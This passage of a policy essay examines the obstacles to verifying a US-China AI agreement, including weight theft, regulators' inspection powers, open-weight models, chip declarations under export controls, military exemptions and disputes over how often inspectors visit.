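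AI models are also easier to steal than missiles, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. This makes managed access more important than in most nuclear inspections. It would also justify refusing access for commercial rather than military reasons, since a Chinese company might worry about an American competitor as much as about the Pentagon.

Private companies own many of the data centres, and their governments would have to make them cooperate. Beijing already has some of the powers it would need. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, notes that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. But the rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing presence inside a laboratory while it develops a model.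 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has clearly put one institution in charge of evaluating advanced models, so foreign inspectors would have no obvious counterpart in either country.

Some Chinese companies publish their model weights, so foreigners can test those models without Beijing's permission. No country has ever published its warhead designs for others to test. But published weights do not show how much computing power a company used or whether it has a more capable unreleased model. If a later test finds a danger, an agreement cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

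Export controls make even a chip count sensitive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that methods developed to enforce the controls could later help verify an AI agreement. That may be efficient for the United States, but it gives China a reason to distrust the methods. If a Chinese company declared 20,000 restricted American chips, US officials would want to know who had sold them. Washington could promise not to use declarations to punish past purchases, but it would then have to let China keep chips the controls were meant to block.

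### What Washington would refuse to show

The United States would also have secrets to protect, starting with the weights and training code of its most advanced models. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had security likely to stop cybercriminal groups, let alone a leading foreign intelligence service. Companies may have improved their security since, but the US government would still not want Chinese inspectors to bring their own equipment into a laboratory. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed giving independent evaluators employee-level access to laboratories during model development. However, Beijing might not accept an evaluator that an American company would accept.

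American intelligence agencies and armed forces would presumably demand exemptions as well. The United States already has one in its Additional Protocol with the IAEA. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports an analyst's view that both countries stayed out of the declaration partly because military AI involves secrets that make verification extremely difficult. The United States could hardly ask to inspect Chinese military data centres if it refused inspections of its own.

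Chips could cause another dispute. If inspectors relied on security features built into American chips, China would want proof that the designers had not added a hidden way to spy on users. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a scan of the finished chip with its design files, but American companies would then have to disclose some of their most valuable designs, in a field where their government restricts sales to China.

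Some American specialists would leave these questions out of the talks altogether. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the new dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations on export controls or access to American models. The draft treaty would concede much more. Its drafters admit that it would surrender the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information, but they accept this because they believe unrestricted development could kill everyone. A government that considered that outcome unlikely would have much less reason to accept the same inspections.

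Even if both governments wanted an agreement, they might disagree about how much uncertainty to tolerate. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number followed directly from the science, and the two sides never agreed on a complete ban. American and Chinese negotiators could agree that visiting three of ten data centres gives a 76 per cent chance of catching a violation over four rounds, and still disagree about whether 76 per cent is enough.
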